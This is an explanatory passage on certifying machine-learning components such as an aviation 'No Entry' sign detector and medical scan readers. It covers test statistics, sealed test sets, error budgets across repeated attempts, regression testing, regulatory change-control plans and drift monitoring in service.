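EASA suggests that the authority ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment. It also suggests asking which parts the authority can check itself and which need an independent assessor.

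In an AMLAS safety case, the test result supports the claim that the component meets a requirement only when combined with other claims. Paterson and colleagues want the developer to argue that the test data are sufficient, that the test platform resembles the real one and that the verification was independent of development. In their example, the car will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera. The team removes the German signs that don't apply and argues that the cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance. A reviewer might reasonably ask for a test with the car's own camera, since equal resolution doesn't guarantee equal recall.

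A component can be accepted with known faults. Under the draft ED-324/ARP6983, a model can be "correct and qualified" with *Open Problem Reports*, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. In aviation software, these are records of known problems that remain at approval. For the sign detector, a report might describe a type of faded sign that the network often misses and explain why the total still meets the limit.

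### What can follow a failed test

Suppose the detector fails to confirm 6 signs in the 14,978 encounters, 5 of them in rain at dusk. The developer has several options.

The developers can retrain the network with more images of rain at dusk. But once they have studied the six failures, those encounters belong to the development data, so the retrained network needs a new test.

The developer can also remove rain at dusk from the operational design domain. If 300 of the encounters were in this condition, removing them leaves 1 failure in 14,678. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3.2 in 10,000, so the detector still fails, even on the data the team used to choose the new boundary. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this kind of boundary with a detector that falls below its required score once fog exceeds 0.5 on their scale.

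Adding a mitigation changes what the network has to achieve. If an airport map and satellite position caught four out of five missed signs, the network could fail in 10 of 10,000 encounters and the system would still meet its limit of 2 in 10,000. The developer would need evidence that the mitigation catches that share of the network's actual misses.

Safety engineers might instead give the detector a larger share of the failure budget. Doubling its share from a tenth to a fifth would raise the limit to 4 in 10,000 without changing the objective for the whole system. This is legitimate if other parts need less than their share, but a reviewer should be wary of spare budget found only after a failed test. If none of these options works, the developer has to reject the component or use it where its failures do less harm.

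### Why testing until success proves little

A component exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The table gives this chance for the zero-failure test of 14,978 encounters, including for components worse than the limit.

| Attempts | Exactly at the limit | 1.5 times the limit | Twice the limit |
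|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 5% |

Repeating the test mostly lets through components that are at the limit or slightly above it. A developer who reports only the tenth test would claim 95% confidence, although the whole procedure provides only 60%.

If the component hasn't changed between attempts, the earlier results still count. Suppose the detector fails twice in the first 14,978 encounters and never in the next 14,978. It would pass on the second test alone, but the two tests together have 2 failures in 29,956 encounters. That supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 2.1 in 10,000, which is slightly too high.

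Reusing a test set can be much worse than repeating the test on new data. For example, a network that fails in 5 of every 10,000 encounters might fail about 7 times in the test. If the developers add the signs it failed on to the training data, retrain the network and run the same test again, it may pass every case even though its failure rate at all other signs is still close to 5 in 10,000.

### Sealed test sets and a budget of attempts

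The simplest remedy is to collect fresh data for every attempt and divide the permitted error probability among the attempts. If three attempts are allowed, each gets 5% / 3, or 1.67%, and needs 20,470 encounters without a failure instead of 14,978. The chance of ever accepting a version at or above the limit then stays below 5%.

A developer who can't predict the number of attempts can assign half of the 5% to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%. The first test needs 18,443 encounters, and each later test needs about 3,465 more than the one before.

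Collecting that much data repeatedly is expensive, so an independent party could keep one *sealed test set*, like the verification data in AMLAS, and run the tests itself. The more the developers learn from each result, the fewer times the set can be reused.

If the developers learn only "pass" or "fail", and testing stops at the first pass, the same correction works as with fresh data. Before the third attempt, they know only that the first two failed. They could have planned in advance what to build after two failures, so the test set has had no further influence on the third version. Three attempts on the same sealed set of 20,470 encounters are therefore acceptable.

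If the independent party grades each failed attempt on a scale of ten, the developers could respond differently to each grade, so there are ten possible second versions and a hundred possible third versions. Including the first version, the correction must cover 111 candidates, and the test requires about 38,500 encounters without a failure. If the developers see the failed images, the number of possible responses is practically unlimited, and the next attempt requires fresh data.

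A drawback of this secrecy is that a developer who is told only "fail" doesn't know what to fix. The developer therefore needs a good internal test set to find weaknesses before using up one of the official attempts. The sealed set also becomes outdated when the signs or the cameras change.

### What a new version requires

A frozen component becomes a new version whenever someone retrains or converts it again. Some of the old evidence may still apply:

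| Change | What the developer can reuse | What the developer needs to add |
|---|---|---|
| New processor, same trained model | Test results, if the outputs match closely enough | Comparison of outputs, timing tests |
| Retraining with more snow images | Requirement, and the test set if it is still sealed | New results in all conditions, including those without snow |
| New camera | Requirement and sampling plan | New images, or proof that the camera makes no relevant difference |
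| More airports | Results for the original airports | Tests at the new airports and a new operational profile |

Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment checks to the first release and every later update. Even a newer version of a software library requires evidence that it is compatible with the old one.

A *regression test* checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a learned component, it should have two parts. The first is a permanent collection of difficult cases and past failures, which is good for detecting old problems that return. Like any set of hard cases, this collection provides little information about the failure rate.

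The second part runs the old and new versions on the same random sample of encounters. When they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements need labels. Suppose the new version corrects 12 of the old version's failures and introduces 4 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 4% of the time. The new version is probably better, but the comparison doesn't show that it meets the limit. The team should also look at the four new failures individually, since they may all come from the same kind of sign.

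The comparison can support an upper limit on the new failure rate:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of newly introduced failures

If the old version only just passed with 14,978 encounters, its upper limit is already 2 failures in 10,000, which leaves no room for new failures. If it instead passed 60,000 encounters, its upper limit is 0.5 in 10,000, and the new version can add at most 1.5 failures in 10,000. Showing this takes about 20,000 encounters without a new failure, which is more than a complete new test would need, so the comparison saves labelling work but not encounters. Because the two bounds each have 95% confidence, their joint confidence is at least 90%.

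If the stored encounters are still sealed, they can be used for a complete new test. Running all 179,736 images takes only about five hours at ten images per second.

### Plans that approve changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

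A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A plan for a scan reader might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that recall is still at least 0.92 overall and 0.85 for patients with dense breast tissue. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. A version that looks for a different disease would fall outside the plan.

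A plan that allows yearly updates also means repeated testing. If ten successive versions were exactly at the limit and each faced a fresh test at 95% confidence, the chance of releasing at least one would again be 40%. An authority that wants 95% confidence across the whole series should therefore ask for an error budget in the plan.

European aviation rules classify each design change when it arises. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability, and major otherwise. A company with the right approval can accept minor changes itself, while major ones usually go to EASA. It would be hard to show that retraining has no appreciable effect on reliability without repeating the performance test. EASA's September 2026 overview includes change management in the evidence authorities should consider, but doesn't describe a way to approve a series of retrained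 versions in advance. An applicant could still agree on a test procedure for future versions, which would make each approval more predictable.

The EU AI Act is another reason to plan changes carefully. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act's duties for high-risk AI used as a safety component in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service will be covered only if their design changes significantly from that date. The Act applies directly to medical devices but relies on sector legislation for civil aviation. A significant redesign could therefore bring a hospital's existing scan reader under the new duties.

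### Learning from service

In a year, Rushby's example fleet flies 300,000 hours and would pass about 150,000 "No Entry" signs, ten times as many as in the acceptance test. If the detector failed to confirm 12 of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.3 in 10,000, which confirms the test result. With 45 failures, even the lower limit would be 2.3 in 10,000, and the developer would have to conclude that the component no longer meets its requirement or never met it.

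But someone has to notice the failures. When the detector misses a sign, the pilots usually see the sign and stop, so nothing unusual happens. If crews reported only a tenth of the misses, a detector exactly at its limit would appear to fail 3 times a year instead of 30. The operator could look for unreported misses by comparing alerts with an airport map or having people review a random sample of recordings.

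Service data on rarer failures accumulate slowly, even when every failure is reported. A component that fails once in 100,000 flight hours would fail about three times a year in this fleet. Suppose its failure rate doubles, and the operator raises an alarm when the total count exceeds a threshold that keeps the probability of a false alarm below 5%.

| Years of data after the change | Failures expected before the doubling | Failures expected after it | Chance of an alarm |
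|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 39% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 65% |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 79% |

Operators can detect changes in the inputs much sooner. If 12% of encounters normally occur at dusk, a month with 12,500 encounters should include 1,500 at dusk, give or take 70. A month with 1,800 would clearly indicate *drift*, a change in the data the component receives. The developer can then reweight the test results, but if the signs themselves look different, new tests are needed.

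*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring both inputs and outputs for drift, but finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on TÜV Austria's audits, lists missing drift controls among the common problems auditors found. A developer should decide before release which changes will trigger an investigation, a new test or a shutdown, for the same reason it fixes the acceptance criteria before the test.

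Service experience can also show that the original requirement was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, it emerged that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. A test that counted only wrong classifications would have scored those cases as successes. The discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis.
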